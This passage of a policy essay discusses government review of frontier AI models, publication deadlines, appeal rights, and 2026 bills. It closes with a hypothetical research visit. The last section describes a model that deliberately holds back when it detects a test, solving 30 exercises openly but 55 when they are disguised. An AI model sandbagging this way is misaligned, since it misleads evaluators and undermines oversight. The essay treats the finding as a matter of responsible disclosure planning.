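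A time limit on government review protects researchers only if missing it has a consequence. Agencies have 30 days to decide whether to classify an outsider's finding, but nothing happens if they take longer. An older research grant did include a consequence. In 1980 the NSA objected to grant proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two inventors of the RSA cipher, because it thought publishing the results would seriously harm national security. The National Science Foundation funded both anyway. Adleman's grant required him to submit results that might need classifying and to delay publication, but only if the government finished its review within 60 days. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the clause and negotiated different wording.

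Under a rule like Adleman's, researchers may publish if the reviewer doesn't object by the deadline, so an official can't block a paper by ignoring it. But an overworked reviewer may object to everything just before the deadline, or claim that the review period hasn't started because the submission is incomplete. The agreement should therefore define when the review period starts, limit extensions, and require reviewers to identify the passages they object to. Even then, a missed deadline doesn't permit publication of information that an official has already classified or that the Atomic Energy Act makes secret.

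An independent appeal guards against careless objections. In the cryptographers' scheme, the NSA chose only a minority of the committee, but both disputed papers were settled by agreement, so there is little evidence of how well the committee would have judged a contested case. The existing classification panel's backlog is too long for it to be useful for a paper about this year's models. De Mooy wants developers to receive written reasons, with narrow national security redactions, and a right of appeal to another authority. Researchers need the same, plus a deadline for the appeal. At least one member of the appeal panel should understand machine learning and have the clearance to read the objection in full.

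### Proposals in 2026

Most current proposals would make the government's testing of models more open without requiring it to publish what it finds. De Mooy goes furthest. She would have the government publish the capabilities that trigger a review, annual statistics on how many models it reviewed and the outcomes, and prompt notice of any model it restricts. If a review missed its deadline, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Classification would protect particular technical findings but not the fact that a review had happened.

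Publishing the criteria would be a modest step. Outsiders currently depend on leaks even to learn the scope of the reviews. Semafor, for example, cited a Politico report that the reviews would cover only top-tier models from American developers. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* pointed out that reviews of drugs, vehicles and environmental permits involve some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that outsiders can eventually examine. In Homeland Security Newswire, Londoño argued that Congress should write the framework into law so that it can outlast changes of administration.

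A policy memo on Executive Order 14409, accompanying the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), objects that the NSA both helps to set the classified threshold for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests. For each standard, they would report that the model exceeded it, that it did not, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA's director would still decide which models are covered.

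The memo estimates the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards, for 15 to 30 evaluations a year at the start. Even the lowest figure is twice the American testing centre's budget. The research centres don't depend on AI companies for money, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay for the evaluations. The reports would also be classified. The plan might catch mistakes, but it would contribute almost nothing to open alignment research.

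The federation's other recommendation is that NIST take public comments on, and then publish, criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to covered models. This would have a one-time cost of about $2.5 million. Partners would have to show a specific need, adequate security and a willingness to log their use. The criteria are written for companies that protect critical infrastructure, so safety researchers would benefit only if NIST added a category for them.

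Several bills in Congress deal with disclosure, mostly by companies:

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| AI Systems Transparency Act | Senators Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford | Public information on the data models collect and the safeguards against misuse and dangerous operation |
| Foundation model transparency bill | Representatives Beyer, Lawler and Jacobs | Documentation of testing and training data before commercial deployment, with an exemption for fully open-source models |
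| FRONTIER Act, as being rewritten | Representative Trahan | More reporting of safety incidents, plus disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Not named in De Mooy's account | Notice from the Commerce Department to congressional leaders and committees after a report of a serious incident |
| American AI Security Act | Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler | NSA review of covered models before release |

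The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both the Senate's transparency bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*) and the second bill, which FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* describes. The Senate bill would also require companies to update their disclosures for new models, according to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*. Documentation of testing would give outside researchers something to check, but a summary may not have enough detail for them to repeat an experiment.

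Trahan had earlier worked with Republican Jay Obernolte on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Her new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, as Lau and colleagues noted.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make the government's reviews of AI models compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the agency missed the deadline. A similar rule for publishing findings would be easy to draft, but the article mentions none, so the bill could give the government many more findings without making any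 of them public.

In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for compulsory, independent and transparent evaluations. Requiring the government's own testers to publish at least a summary of their findings would help alignment research more than most of these bills would. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

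### Dividing up the two-week visit

A paper about the invented two-week visit would contain more kinds of material than the three findings. The researcher could divide this material as follows.

| Material | Where it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The model holds back when it detects a test | Public paper | It warns people that other scores may be too low, and nobody can attack anything with it |
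| Short passages of the model's reasoning, without any attack steps | Public paper | They are the evidence that it held back on purpose |
| (b) The method, with code and a demonstration on an open-weight model | Public paper | Other researchers can check it and use it on their own models |
| 60 of the 100 exercises, if they contain no secret or dangerous material | Public paper | Others need examples to repeat the comparison |
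| The other 40 exercises | Annex | Developers could train future models on published exercises, which would spoil the test |
| (c) The scores of 30 and 55 | Annex until the model's release | They could tell a hostile state that the model is worth stealing, but anyone can measure a released model |
| Full transcripts of the solved exercises | Annex until the flaws they exploit are repaired | They may contain working attacks |

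The public paper still has to show that the effect is large. It could report that disguising the exercises raised the number solved by at least half, which is true of a rise from 30 to 55. If someone later published the ordinary score of 30, readers could work out that the real score was at least 45. That leak seems acceptable, because the paper's main purpose is to warn people that ordinary scores may be too low.

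The developer and CAISI would receive the annex, along with two or three outside evaluators who could check the scores and say publicly whether the results support the paper's claim. The researcher should ask the university's export office before sending the transcripts to an evaluator abroad, because material held back from publication loses the exemption for open research.

The access agreement should cover all of this before the visit begins, because the researcher will have little bargaining power afterwards. CAISI and the developer could have 30 days from receiving the draft to object in writing to particular passages. If neither objected, the researcher could publish the paper. If either did, the disputed passages would move to the annex and the rest of the paper would be published on time, while a small panel would have another 30 days to decide on the disputed passages.
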